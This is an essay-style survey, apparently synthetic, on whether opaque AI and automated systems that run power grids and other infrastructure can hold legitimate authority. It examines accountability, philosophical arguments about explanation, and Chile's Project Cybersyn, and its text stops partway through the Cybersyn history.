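# Authority and Legitimacy of Opaque Autonomous Systems That Run a Society's Infrastructure

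## Terms, and how far machines run infrastructure today

Infrastructure means the shared systems that other activity depends on, such as power, water, transport, payments, communications and the supply of goods. Automatic equipment has run large parts of these systems for decades, and operators are now adding artificial intelligence (AI). Few of the people who depend on these systems can see how they work, and in some cases the engineers cannot fully explain them either. This raises questions for political philosophy and law as much as for engineering about when such a system has any right to decide what people get, and who is accountable when it goes wrong.

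Switching on a kettle sets off a chain of automatic responses in the electricity grid. The kettle draws two or three kilowatts, so for a moment demand slightly exceeds generation. The extra energy comes from the generators' spinning mass, which slows slightly and lowers the frequency of the alternating current. Governors, the devices that regulate turbine speed, detect the drop and admit more steam or water. Over the following minutes, software at a control centre adjusts the output of selected power stations. Other software drew up most of their schedule the day before, using forecasts in which this kettle was a tiny part of the morning peak. Nobody approves these steps for each kettle, and the first happen within seconds, too quickly for anyone to do so.

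### Authority, legitimacy and opacity

Supplying electricity is usually just a service, but it becomes a matter of authority when there is too little to go round. If the grid's frequency falls too far, relays cut off districts at thresholds that engineers chose in advance, so that the rest of the grid stays up. Authority is the power to settle what others must do or will get, and the relay settings determine who loses electricity first. Legitimacy is the rightfulness of such a power, as distinct from its efficiency, its accuracy or the public's acceptance of it. A disconnection scheme might save the grid every time without drawing complaints, and a resident could still ask who had the right to put another district ahead of hers. Philosophers disagree about what confers that right, and about whether people must be able to understand a power before it can be rightful.

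Opacity is the inability of a given person to find out how or why a system acted, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. The engineer who set a relay can tell why it cut off a household, but the household cannot. Jenna Burrell's 2016 classification of opacity in machine learning separates three causes. The first is secrecy, where a company or a state withholds how its system works to guard a trade secret or to keep others from gaming it. The second is lack of expertise, since only specialists can follow a program even if anyone is free to read it. The third is the complexity of the model itself. A machine-learning model derives its behaviour from data, and the result is spread over a great many numerical values that need not match any line of reasoning that even a specialist could follow. Infrastructure adds a fourth cause outside that classification, dispersal,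 in which many parties each supply a piece of the system and may understand their own piece, but nobody can explain the outcome.

A single plant can have all four problems. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and eight other agencies, from seven countries in all, issued *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that monitor and control physical equipment such as pumps, turbines and signals. The agencies warn that vendors may not disclose functions that make outside connections, that staff may misread what an AI system tells them, and that the model's decisions may be hard to understand. They also tell operators to settle who is responsible for what among the AI's manufacturer, the equipment supplier, the integrator and any company that manages the service.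 Each problem needs its own remedy. Forcing a vendor to disclose its model addresses secrecy but doesn't make the model easier to interpret, and even a perfectly interpretable model is little help if the fault arose in the handover between two contractors.

### Accountability, and what prompts anyone to ask for it

People often use "accountability" loosely to mean good conduct. Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined it narrowly enough to test. He describes it as a relationship between an actor and a forum, in which the actor is obliged to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The forum may be a court, a parliament, an audit office, a superior or a journalist. The process moves from information to debate, then to judgement and its consequences. The consequences can be formal, such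 as a fine, or informal, such as a ruined reputation, and another body may impose them, as when an ombudsman exposes a failing and parliament acts on it. Scholars have disputed whether accountability requires the possibility of sanctions. Bovens holds that it does, because without that possibility the actor is only providing information. *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, a later scholarly treatment, describes much the same steps as the usual way to break the relationship down.

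Publishing an automated system's code or records is not enough for accountability, because transparency does not give anyone in particular the job of examining them. Bovens also treats the actor as a person or an organisation. A controller that trips a power line cannot justify its actions or be meaningfully penalised, so a person or a company has to answer for it and be able to find out what it did. Opacity undermines accountability at the first step, because a forum that receives no usable explanation has little to debate and a poor basis for judging.

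Dispersal causes a different problem, which Bovens discusses as the problem of many hands. He had public bodies in mind, where many officials handle a policy and officials leave before the results are known, so that conduct emerges from "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions". A forum can hold to account the organisation as a whole, the person at the top, every member for the acts of all, or each individual in proportion to what he or she did. Bovens considers the individual approach the most morally adequate, but it requires the most tracing of who did what, which dispersal prevents. Holding the organisation to account avoids that work only if one organisation is clearly the right one. If a failure passes through five companies, the forum has the same difficulty tracing what each company did.

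Public officials are politically accountable to ministers, ministers to parliament, and parliament to voters. But in the United States, 80 percent of the owners and operators of critical infrastructure are private companies, according to OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things*. These companies are accountable to voters only through whatever laws and regulators the state has put in place.

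People also have to notice a system before they can ask about it. In *Steps Toward an Ecology of Infrastructure*, Star and Ruhleder (1996) argued that a thing is infrastructure for particular people during a particular activity. They rejected the common picture of infrastructure as a substrate that people build, maintain and then forget. For example, the electricity grid is in the background for someone boiling a kettle, while control-room staff work on it all day. Susan Leigh Star developed the idea in a 1999 article, whose best-known point, as summarized in *Notes on Susan Leigh Star's The Ethnography of Infrastructure* (2020), is that infrastructure becomes visible when it breaks. This happened to American air passengers in autumn 2026, when flights stopped nationwide because of a fault that Hindustan Times' *How AI Can Prevent More System Outages* traces to a single router.

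Star's observation poses a problem for accountability. If forums examine a system only after it breaks down, one that works reliably but treats some people badly may never come before them. Even after a breakdown reveals that a system exists, finding out why it failed can take months.

### How much is autonomous now

No one has a full count of the AI systems used in infrastructure. RAND Europe's *AI monitoring and threat modelling in the UK’s critical national infrastructure* describes a project with the British government's AI Security Institute to develop a way of monitoring them, because there is "limited visibility" of where operators have deployed AI and how far they depend on it. It adds that the resulting weaknesses may build up gradually and go unnoticed until after a disruption, which is Star's point again. In *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come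 first*, Lee (2026) goes further and claims that industrial firms are adopting AI faster than they are extending security monitoring to their operational systems. Lee runs Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity company, and so has an interest in that conclusion, but the RAND Europe project suggests that even governments lack the figures to check it.

The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners describes where automated systems are used in infrastructure, but not how many there are. It uses the Purdue Model, a long-established way of dividing industrial systems into levels, from the equipment that touches the physical process up to the company's office networks.

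| Level | What is there | Uses of AI in the guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0: field devices | Sensors and actuators | Supplying data to train predictive models; identifying deviations |
| 1: local controllers | Devices that regulate one process or line | Small pre-trained models that detect anomalies, balance load or maintain a safe state |
| 2: local supervision | Control software and operators' screens for one process or line | Early signs of equipment trouble, with alerts to staff |
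| 3: site-wide supervision | Systems that monitor and support a site or region | Maintenance forecasts; recommendations to operators |
| 4 and 5: business networks | Company IT | Language models and agents for office workflow; analysis of plant data and threats |

Predictive models typically sit at levels 0 to 3, close to the equipment, and large language models at levels 4 and 5, where they often work on data that the operator has exported from the plant. This split makes sense because developers usually build randomness into language models, so the same input can produce different outputs, and because the models can fabricate plausible falsehoods. The agencies advise that such models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. The table mixes established uses with potential ones and doesn't give the number of plants that have any of them, but it establishes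 that a learned model could already be part of the chain of systems that powers the kettle. For example, the agencies mention load balancing in local controllers and vendors that build models of grid frequency into their devices.

The term "AI in infrastructure" often covers systems that raise quite different problems. Rule-based automation follows instructions that engineers wrote. It includes the logic routines of industrial controllers and some of the safety systems that shut equipment down. An autonomous system selects and carries out actions without a person approving each one. Much of this older machinery is therefore autonomous, although a specialist with access can read its rules. Advisory AI learns from data and gives a forecast or recommendation to a person who decides. One example in the guidance is a maintenance system with read-only access to plant data, which can recommend a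 repair but cannot change anything in the plant. AI that acts combines learned behaviour with control. It may be a small model in a controller or an AI agent, which is software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions towards a goal, often over many steps.

Current examples are mostly advisory. Argonne National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, has a model that analyses the possible configurations of a power grid. MeriTalk's *DOE, Laboratories Turning to AI to Secure Electric Grid* (2026) reported in November that, according to a manager at the laboratory, in demonstration projects the model did computations 4,000 times faster than most utilities can. HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* mentions uses that are nearer to control than analysis, with utilities using AI to optimise load balancing and transport systems using it to coordinate traffic, though "use" can cover anything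 from a suggestion on a screen to a command. OpenMined describes a similar range among American operators, from dashboards to real-time load management and, recently, decision support by several agents working together. Among the cases that follow, the British Post Office's Horizon system was conventional accounting software, the Federal Aviation Administration's planning tool for air traffic is advisory, and some small businesses now have AI agents in charge of their daily trade.

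### Records, skills and the room to intervene

CISA and its partners offer voluntary guidance on keeping AI accountable for operators who install it. They distinguish explainability, which concerns why a system made a particular decision, from transparency, which concerns how the system as a whole works and how its makers developed it. When poor explainability keeps staff from diagnosing a fault, they take longer to recover from it. The agencies encourage operators to look for interpretable models and to request documentation of how outputs were produced. They also acknowledge that today's explanation tools may not be adequate for operational technology, which they treat as an open question, so an operator who buys an opaque model now has no assurance that a later tool will explain its decisions.

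An audit trail, a lasting, time-ordered record of what a system did, is more attainable. The agencies want operators to log inputs, outputs and times, and to give the AI its own identity in the logs so that an investigator can tell its actions from those of an employee or another machine. A forum could use such a log to establish what the system received and what it did next, but might still not learn why it did it. The agencies acknowledge that a robust trail of AI decisions may be difficult to produce even where regulators require one.

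CISA and its partners warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss a danger because the AI missed it. They recommend training operators to check outputs against other evidence, including their own senses, and designing systems that can revert to conventional automation or manual control. The agencies hold humans ultimately responsible for functional safety. They advise operators to limit AI's active control of equipment unless a person takes part in the decision (a "human in the loop"), because trouble in an active system can escalate before anyone is aware of it.

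The safeguard relies on a skill that the technology erodes. A person in the loop protects the plant only if she can recognise a wrong output and knows what to do without the model. The agencies answer that taking part in decisions keeps operators' skills up. That is plausible for an operator who weighs a few difficult recommendations a day, but much less so for one who has approved a thousand correct ones in a row.

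Rare emergencies make this worse. Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, argue that AI built to handle uncertainty that can be represented statistically struggles with cascading failures and crises that fall outside its training assumptions. An operator also most needs to take over during such events. They propose bounded autonomy, with four modes of oversight matched to sectors by task complexity, risk and the severity of consequences. On that approach, a single rule about human approval for all infrastructure would be a mistake.

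Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) write in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, that AI is becoming essential to managing the American energy grid, keeping transport safe and protecting communications networks. They expect people to have fewer opportunities to step in while events unfold, or to reverse course afterwards, as AI gradually displaces human labour. AI also depends on infrastructure, since its data centres need power, water and telecommunications. They compare this shift to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet and took on cyber threats that they are still struggling to contain, but they think the stakes are higher this time. A failed control system at a utility may cause a blackout or cut off the water supply, whereas a failed model at a bank may cause a needless fraud alert.

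Nobody has counted the uses of AI in infrastructure, and much of what the December 2025 guidance describes is still AI advising human operators, so "essential" is a strong word. But Pendleton and colleagues' argument does not depend on AI taking direct control. If a utility cuts staff because the forecasts are good, and the remaining staff get out of practice, it can lose the ability to run without the model even though people still operate all the controls. That would take away the power to stop, which is the legal and practical ability to halt all or part of a system with consequences that society can bear. They want safeguards now, before changing course becomes too expensive. Star's work gives some support to this urgency, since another property on her list is that infrastructure grows on an installed base and inherits its limitations. Utilities that connected old control equipment to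 the internet have been dealing with that equipment's limitations for thirty years.

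## Whether an authority that cannot be understood can be legitimate

Suppose a company runs the electricity network for a large region. In a shortage, it cuts off power to some districts, which is called load shedding. Its engineers used to choose the districts from a list they had drawn up in advance. Now a machine-learning model chooses them during each shortage, using data on demand, weather and the state of the lines. Over several winters, the model has cut off fewer households than the engineers did, and for less time, and fewer people who depend on medical equipment at home have ended up in hospital. Nobody, including the people who built the model, can explain why it picks one district and spares another. A resident who has lost power three times this winter wants to know what right anyone has to do this to her.

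This hypothetical case is deliberately favorable to the model, which is assumed to work better than the engineers. Critics of automated decisions can usually point to errors or bias, but here an objection has to rest on the model's opacity or on who controls it.

### The argument from publicity

The philosopher Seth Lazar argues in *Legitimacy, Authority, and the Political Value of Explanations* (2022) that opacity is a fault even in a power that does good. He defines power as the ability to shape other people's prospects, options and attitudes without their being able to do the same to you. The network company has this sort of power over the resident. New software can increase such power or give it to someone new. His example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Before such tools existed, people could influence bail decisions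 across many American jurisdictions only through legislatures and courts. Now the head of the company that makes COMPAS can do so by telling engineers to build in one idea of fairness instead of another.

Lazar's first premise is that good results alone don't normally make power permissible, because one person's power over another conflicts with freedom and social equality whatever its results. Power must also meet two standards, both of which are called "legitimacy" in everyday speech. Procedural legitimacy concerns how someone exercises power. They must stay within defined limits, follow rules that people know in advance, treat like cases alike, and be subject to challenge and removal. Proper authority requires that whoever holds the power has a right to it, which Lazar grounds in authorisation by the people subject to it, usually through democratic processes. He allows that a sufficiently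 important goal can override both standards. The network company might therefore act permissibly if it used an unexplained method once to prevent a national collapse, but that excuse is much weaker for a method it uses every winter.

Lazar's second premise is that both standards depend on publicity. The people who authorise a power must be able to determine that its holder is exercising it legitimately and with proper authority, or they can't hold the powerful to any limits. Authorisation also resembles consent, which carries little moral weight when the person giving it doesn't know what she is agreeing to. Lazar imagines a town that uses a computer to appoint a thousand litter constables at random, in secret and without keeping a record. When one of them orders you to pick up litter, he can't show that he is a constable, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give him any authority.

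Lazar makes the bolder claim that a person who cannot tell whether the powerful treat her as an equal does not have an equal relationship with them, because social relations depend partly on how the participants understand them. A critic could reply that the company might be treating her fairly without her knowing, in which case she lacks only the assurance of equality. The point about accountability is harder to answer, because a limit that nobody can check does little to restrain anyone.

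To determine whether power is rightful, people need to know how its holders reached their decisions and who took part, so the powerful must be able to explain those decisions. Secret, complex or inscrutable software makes them harder to explain. Opacity therefore puts legitimacy at risk, but it does not follow that every opaque system lacks legitimacy. Lazar treats legitimacy and authority as matters of degree and thinks that operators could already explain far more than they do.

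### What an adequate explanation contains, and who can demand it

According to Lazar, an explanation gives its audience the information it needs to reach a justified understanding, and the information needed depends on the audience's abilities and purposes. An engineer repairing the load-shedding model needs to know how it works internally, while citizens need to know whether the company is using its power rightfully. The company therefore owes its explanation primarily to the political community that authorises it, but also to the resident whose electricity it cut. Most legal rights to an explanation, by contrast, belong to the individual whom a decision affects.

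The standard is what a reasonably competent citizen could follow. The company doesn't have to write to every household after every cut, as long as it can produce an explanation when someone with standing asks for one, and it may explain the system as a whole where explaining single decisions is impractical. The explanation has to cover a good deal, as the load-shedding case shows:

| Subject of the explanation | Question in the load-shedding case |
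|---|---|
| Rules | What did the company tell the model to minimise, and does that match the law on who has priority? |
| Evidence | Which data did the model learn from, and should any of it, such as unpaid bills, have a bearing on who loses power? |
| Like cases | Would the same district have kept its power if its residents had been richer? |
| Robustness | Would a slightly different forecast, or another model that performs equally well, have picked a different district? |
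| Reasons | Do the features behind the selection bear on need, or do they only correlate with something that does? |
| Human responsibility | Who chose the target, approved the model and could have overruled it? |
| Authorisation | Which law or licence allows the company to make this choice? |

The company could answer most of these questions without understanding the model's inner workings. It knows what target it set and what data it supplied, and it can test the model by changing one input at a time. Even the simplest answer can matter a great deal, as it did with Robodebt, an Australian system that sent thousands of demands to repay benefits. The class action against the government revealed that the system averaged people's income, a rule that Lazar says it had no business applying.

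The question about reasons is the hardest to answer. Suppose that people in poorer districts are less likely to go to hospital when their medical equipment fails. A model trained on hospital admissions would then underestimate the harm that blackouts do in those districts, and would send more of them there. The company's figures would improve while people suffered more. A test that varied income might expose this, but only if someone thought to run it. No one should therefore rely on the claim that the model does better than the engineers without some explanation of how the model works.

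Full publication could show an attacker which districts the model would drop. Lazar argues that in such cases the powerful can explain themselves to the public's representatives in a secure setting, as he thinks armed forces should when they use AI. A regulator or a parliamentary committee could examine the model on the resident's behalf.

Defenders of opaque systems often reply that humans are opaque too. An engineer who explains why she ranked one district above another may be rationalising after the fact. Lazar responds that institutions don't need access to her actual reasoning, because she can still show what procedure she followed, what evidence she had, and whether she was entitled to decide.

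Another reply comes from medicine, where most patients would choose a treatment that demonstrably works over an inferior one that doctors understand. Lazar accepts the intuition but attributes it to conditions that are often missing elsewhere: trials can verify the treatment, patients have grounds to trust their doctors, and doctor and patient want the same thing. Load shedding meets these conditions only in part. The company can measure how long cuts last, but no experiment can establish whose hardship ought to count for more. Even if the company means well, residents' interests conflict, because sparing one district means cutting power to another.

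### The threat of algocracy

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* raised a related worry in 2016. An algocracy, in his sense, is a system of governance in which algorithms organise the information behind decisions and so structure and limit what people can do within it, though humans may still be present. He distinguishes two complaints about such systems. The first is that they gather personal data covertly, which is a privacy concern. The second is that they work in ways human reason cannot follow, which he considers at least as serious and a threat to legitimacy.

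Danaher models his argument on the philosopher David Estlund's argument about epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable. If good outcomes make decisions legitimate, and some people are better at recognising good outcomes, then it seems that those people should rule. Estlund resists this conclusion because he holds that a legitimate procedure must rest on reasons that the people subject to it can understand. Danaher applies the same objection to software that a society prefers for its superior judgement. He argues that people must be able to take part in and understand public decisions for those decisions to be legitimate, and that relying on algocratic systems threatens legitimacy because they reduce the scope for both.

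Danaher illustrates the process with Amazon's warehouses. Workers once shelved goods by category, in an order that anyone could learn. Then an algorithm began assigning each item to whatever space was free, which put unrelated products side by side, and workers could not find anything without the software's directions. The system's purpose was still easy to understand, and the warehouse ran more efficiently. Danaher fears that public institutions could become opaque in the same way through a series of small, sensible steps.

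Telling the resident that the model "minimises harm" would not satisfy him. He holds that respecting citizens as moral equals requires that they be able to scrutinise the factors a coercive system uses, though not its finest details. He also doubts that better design will easily solve the problem, because secrecy, the complexity of the models and the interaction of many algorithms are all obstacles.

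Danaher nevertheless does not call for resistance. He says a society that resisted would lose benefits such as smart electricity grids, which use data to make renewable energy more effective. He also takes seriously Tal Zarsky's argument that automated decisions can protect minorities from officials' unconscious biases. Our network engineers might unknowingly have spared districts like their own. Danaher considers several ways to keep people involved, from human review to merging humans with machines, and doubts that any would be enough alone. Applied to load shedding, his position suggests that the company may have good reason to keep the model, but that doing so still sacrifices some legitimacy.

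His premise about participation would also count against the engineers' old list, since residents had no hand in that either and few could have explained it. If legitimacy required every affected person to take part in such technical choices, much of ordinary administration would be illegitimate. The old list did have one advantage over the model, which provides no such list. A local councillor could read the old list, find her district near the top and demand to know why.

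### The case for following the better machine

The strongest philosophical defence of the model starts from the purpose of authority. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the legal philosopher Joseph Raz described authority as a service to those under it. On this service conception, one party normally has authority over another if the second would act better on the reasons that already apply to her by following the first party's directives than by deciding for herself what to do. A patient may do better by taking the dose her pharmacist gives her than by studying the evidence herself, but she loses that benefit if she follows the instruction only when she agrees with it. Raz therefore held that a legitimate directive replaces a person's own weighing of the reasons it takes into account, rather than adding one more reason to weigh.

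Raz's test does not require the authority to explain itself. The engineer on duty already has reasons to protect life, share out hardship and keep the grid stable. If she acts on those reasons better by following the model than by using her own judgement, the test favours following it, even when a selection looks odd to her. An engineer who overrides every surprising choice may discard the ones based on information she lacks.

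Unlike the engineer, the resident receives no directive that she could follow or defy, because her lights just go out. Raz's account explains better why the engineer should defer than why the resident must accept the outage. One could reply that residents share a reason to keep the whole network running, even on nights when they lose their own supply, and that the model serves this reason for all of them. That is plausible, but it shifts the argument to how a community should divide a burden, and showing that an individual complies better with her reasons doesn't settle that.

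Raz added two limits in a 2006 article. The first is that on some matters it is more important that people decide for themselves than that they decide well. A community might say this about who goes without in a shortage. The second is that people must be able to know that an authority is legitimate, because otherwise they could follow the right one only by luck. An independently checked record of the model's performance might meet this second condition without any account of its reasoning. So even Raz's theory calls for a kind of publicity, in the form of evidence that the model is reliable, though this is less demanding than the kind Lazar calls for.

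Justification by results requires even less. On this view, which Richard Arneson defended for democratic government in 2003, a way of deciding is legitimate if it produces better outcomes than the alternatives. The load-shedding example shows how strong this argument can be. If going back to the engineers' list would put several more people in hospital each winter, anyone who insists on it has to tell those people that having an explanation was worth their injuries.

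Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, answer with the example of a friend who is bad with money. Even if you care about her, would act fairly, and would manage her finances better than she does, you are not entitled to take them over. They conclude that skill and good intentions do not settle who has the right to decide. But the analogy is less convincing for a power shortage than for personal finance. Your friend can manage her own money, whereas no district can decide for itself whether the grid has enough power. Someone has to decide for everyone, so competence seems a very good reason to prefer one candidate to another.

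Competence can be judged only against a goal, and a model that minimises the number of households cut off will pick different districts from one that minimises deaths or economic loss. A better record on one of these measures can't show that it was the right measure. Somebody must have chosen it, and good results don't give that person the right to choose. Outcomes may also fail to reveal, for years, that a safeguard against abuse of power has been lost. The Regulatory Review's *The Political Limits of Algorithmic Governance* (2025) describes human institutions as places where officials disagree and resist one another, a friction that the American founders relied on to check concentrated power. An engineer might refuse a minister's order to black out a district that votes for the opposition. Software that carries out whatever its controllers specify removes that obstacle.

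### Whether the usual standards apply to machines

In *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) argues, mainly against Danaher, that opacity can make governance illegitimate only by leading to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. The dispute so far assumes instead that opacity harms legitimacy directly and that this harm must be weighed against results. An official who conceals why she cut off a district, for instance, may be breaching a duty to give reasons or depriving residents of a fair chance to object. Volkov then argues that algorithmic decision-makers don't seem to be subject to these constraints in the relevant sense. The standards for condemning a secretive government therefore apply somewhat less strongly to rule by algorithm.

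Volkov concludes that opponents of algocracy need new grounds for calling it illegitimate, but does not defend algocracy itself. The first half of the argument fits some real cases well. According to *The contractual vacuum*, a study of how public bodies buy AI, the District Court of The Hague found that a Dutch system for detecting welfare fraud violated the right to respect for private life because its interference with that right was not transparent or foreseeable enough. The judges condemned the opacity because of its effect on a right that people already had.

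The second half depends on who the decision-maker is. If an algorithm itself governed, with no person or organisation behind it, one could reasonably doubt that it had duties to breach. But a company bought the load-shedding model, set its target and connected it to the switches. Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, says that talk of an algorithm exercising power is generally shorthand for the power of those who design or deploy it, though he allows for exceptions. The company keeps its duties when it delegates the selection to software. Volkov's challenge would be much more serious for a system that no identifiable body controlled.

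If opacity matters only because of its effects on people's rights and on the duties others owe them, the company could remedy some of the harm without explaining the model. It could warn people of power cuts, compensate districts that are cut off repeatedly, and let an independent body restore power to someone at risk. Lazar would still object that citizens couldn't tell whether those cut off had been selected fairly. The two positions differ on whether that inability is itself a wrong, even when everyone has received the treatment they are entitled to.

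### Acceptance, accuracy and the right to decide

Stone and Mittelstadt argue that much of the writing on automated decisions answers the wrong question. Borrowing categories from Lazar, they distinguish who holds power, how they exercise it and what ends they pursue. Fairness, accuracy and efficiency all concern how power is exercised. Treating a system as legitimate because it is accurate ignores the question of what entitles its controllers to decide at all, and may strengthen a power that nobody granted. In their comparison, the apartheid state could have good reason to enforce laws against murder even though it had no right to rule. By the same reasoning, the load-shedding model's record might justify leaving it on tonight without giving the company a right to run it.

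Stone and Mittelstadt also object to treating public acceptance as legitimacy. Many social scientists follow Max Weber in studying whether people believe an authority is rightful, but such beliefs can be mistaken. The public thought well of Volkswagen and Enron until their misconduct came out. Stone and Mittelstadt add that people grow reluctant to question an institution as it becomes part of daily life. Infrastructure is an extreme example, if Star was right that it mostly goes unnoticed until it breaks.

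Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees that performance is no substitute for a right to rule and cites Stone and Mittelstadt in support. Yet he adopts the sociological meaning of legitimacy whose limits they stress. For him legitimacy is a widespread belief, among those subject to a power, that its holders exercise it rightfully. Opacity undermines it because people who cannot follow the reasons for a decision will take even a correct one to be arbitrary. He proposes three principles for regulation:

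- Integration means making the rules for AI in institutions that the public already recognises as entitled to make them.
- Familiarity means presenting rules and reasons in forms that local people know how to use.
- Contestation means guaranteeing an impartial second look and a remedy.

For load shedding, this could mean that the energy regulator adopts the priorities after public hearings, the company publishes a plain rulebook and a log of changes, and a district can appeal. Abiri doesn't think anyone has to dissect every output. These measures are sensible, and many would also help to meet Lazar's requirement. But the public's belief that the system is legitimate is an unreliable guide to whether they have worked. Abiri reports survey research from China in which orderly legal form, without guaranteed rights or independent courts, made even online censorship seem more legitimate to respondents.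 He warns of "legitimacy-washing", in which companies display procedures that change little. That warning only makes sense if there is some standard for rightful power besides public approval.

Stone and Mittelstadt examine several candidates for that standard, including public reason, the view associated with John Rawls that power must be justifiable on terms no reasonable person would reject. Binns (2018), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, suggested using it to judge the accounts that organisations give of their algorithms. Stone and Mittelstadt argue that public reason was meant for the basic structure of society and cannot settle detailed questions. Most people could accept that hospitals should keep their electricity, for example, but would reasonably disagree about whether to cut off ten thousand flats for an hour or a factory for a day. Stone and Mittelstadt allow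 an exception for technology that has become part of the basic structure, as an electricity network arguably has, but even there public reason would settle the broad priorities at most.

Stone and Mittelstadt are more hopeful about democratic authorisation, because giving citizens equal influence offers a way to settle a question on which citizens will keep disagreeing. This doesn't require everyone to vote on technical matters. Legislatures and regulators authorise insurance companies and set limits on them without fixing each premium, and Stone and Mittelstadt would treat automated systems the same way. They concede that real democracies fall short of equal influence, so democratic authorisation makes these systems legitimate only to a degree.

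This gives the most workable answer to the resident. Parliament could decide which users the company must protect, how often a district may lose power before others take a turn, and which data the model may not use. Experts would then choose the method. How much of the model anyone must understand depends on the rules Parliament sets. A citizen can check a rule about taking turns against the record of past cuts, even if nobody understands the model. But to check a rule that no district may be disadvantaged because it is poor, someone has to investigate what drives the model's selections. Lazar's demand for explanation is strongest for rules of that kind, and a legislature that wants one should not authorise a model that nobody can test for compliance.

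### Private suppliers and the freedom to leave

Much of a society's infrastructure is in private hands, and one may doubt that a private producer needs legitimacy at all. A bakery doesn't have to justify its ovens to the public. If an inexplicable algorithm runs its production and the bread gets worse, customers can judge the bread without understanding the algorithm and buy elsewhere. Lost sales give the owner a reason to fix the problem, so no public inquiry is needed. Requiring political authorisation for every such business would also restrict the freedom of the people who run them. Stone and Mittelstadt accept part of this argument. They hold that companies acting within powers that a legitimate state has already granted don't need fresh authorisation each time they automate, unless automation changes the power or who holds it.

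Lazar distinguishes private bodies by the kind of licence they have. The community merely permits some to exercise power under its laws, without asking them to represent it. These bodies have to show that they are acting within that licence, but may not owe the full range of procedures. Others exercise power on the community's behalf, doing what it could have asked a public authority to do, and he thinks the standards apply to them with much the same force as to the state. The bakery is in the first group. The network company is much closer to a public authority, because it decides who goes without an essential service in an emergency.

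Lazar's more recent lectures concentrate on another kind of private power. The "Algorithmic City" is his name for the network of social relations that algorithms mediate, through services such as search engines, marketplaces and social media. Those who control these intermediaries have power over users, affect the power that users have over one another, and gradually reshape institutions. They can also govern by making an action impossible instead of forbidding it. He excludes AI that only analyses information to help governments allocate resources, so the load-shedding model probably falls outside the City. An online market that matched households' batteries with buyers would fall inside it. The argument from publicity applies to both, because it depends on power and does not require that algorithms mediate social relations.

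Where customers can leave, their staying might count as consent. But valid consent must be informed and voluntary, and the resident's consent in the load-shedding case is neither. She doesn't know how the model treats her district, and only one network supplies her home. In many countries she could switch electricity retailers, but her power would still go off at the same moment. She could buy a generator or move house, but Stone and Mittelstadt point out that people with less money have fewer reasonable alternatives, so those most likely to be stuck with a system have also least validly consented to it.

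Having several suppliers doesn't always solve the problem. If they all use opaque systems, or license the same one, a customer who leaves gets the same treatment elsewhere. She also needs to know that she has a reason to leave, which is easy with stale bread and much harder with a ranking or a personalised price. Lazar adds an objection about fairness between firms. Accepting a careless provider's terms carries moral weight only if a careful provider was available, and being careful costs money, so the careless firm's legitimacy depends on an expense that its competitor bears.

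Customers' freedom to leave can substitute for formal authorisation when a bakery has rivals nearby, but it becomes a weaker substitute as alternatives become fewer, more expensive or more alike. It also doesn't give customers a say in how suppliers run, which would matter more in an economy where people had lost most of their influence over production. Freedom to leave provides almost no authorisation for the network company, which therefore needs a public mandate with enforceable limits.

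Even a public mandate may not be enough if the company bought its model from somebody else. *The contractual vacuum* describes how outsourcing AI can leave a public authority formally responsible for its decisions while others hold the facts needed to review them. A private operator with a public mandate could be in the same position. If its contract gives it no access to the training data, test results or update history, it cannot tell the regulator why the resident lost her power three times, even if it is willing to.

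## Chile's Project Cybersyn, 1971 to 1973

In the early 1970s, Chile's government tried to coordinate much of the country's industry through Project Cybersyn, which used telex machines and a single mainframe computer. The government owned the factories and directed the design of the software. A government in that position should find it easier to explain its decisions than a company that depends on a supplier. The project's designers also wanted factories to keep control of their own work.

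Salvador Allende, a socialist, won the presidency in 1970 with 37 percent of the vote and began nationalising industry through CORFO, the state development corporation. Using letters, project papers and interviews with participants, the historian Eden Medina (2006) reports in *Designing Freedom, Regulating a Nation* that the state soon owned more than it could manage. By the end of 1971 it had taken over all the major mining firms and 68 other companies, and workers had seized factories it had never planned to own. It replaced the old managers with political appointees called interventors, dividing the posts equally among the parties regardless of their candidates' competence. Economic statistics took about six months to collect, so officials might not learn of a shortage until long after it began.

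In July 1971 Fernando Flores, a 28-year-old engineer with a senior post at CORFO, wrote to Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, for help. Beer specialised in applying cybernetics, the study of communication and control in machines and living things, to running companies. He arrived in November, agreed a plan with Flores's team in eight days and took it to Allende, who wanted to be sure that it would decentralise decisions, involve workers and reduce bureaucracy. Beer writes in *Brain of the Firm* that he sketched a five-level model of the state, based on the human nervous system, with the president at the top, and that when he drew the top box, Allende said, "At last, *el pueblo*" (the people). The remark was generous but ignored the question of authority, since most voters had not chosen Allende and he could hardly stand for all of them.

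### The four parts

The first part, Cybernet, was a network of telex machines, which send typed messages over a distance. Medina notes in *Project Cybersyn* that the state telecommunications company had 400 of them in storage, left over from the previous government. The team planned to put one in every nationalised firm and connect them all to the computer in Santiago. Beer would have preferred a small computer in each factory, but Chile couldn't afford them. He described the result as control in real time, though each firm could send its figures only once a day.

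The software, Cyberstride, filtered those figures. Engineers visited each plant, charted how materials flowed through it and chose measures such as stocks, likely bottlenecks and absenteeism, which Beer used as a rough guide to morale. He says ten or a dozen measures per plant were enough, while Medina puts the number at about five. The program compared each new figure with the plant's record, discarded the ordinary ones and estimated whether an unusual one was a passing error, a sudden change of level or the start of a trend. The London branch of Arthur Andersen, a consulting firm, wrote a temporary version that produced its first printout in March 1972, while engineers in Chile worked on the permanent one.

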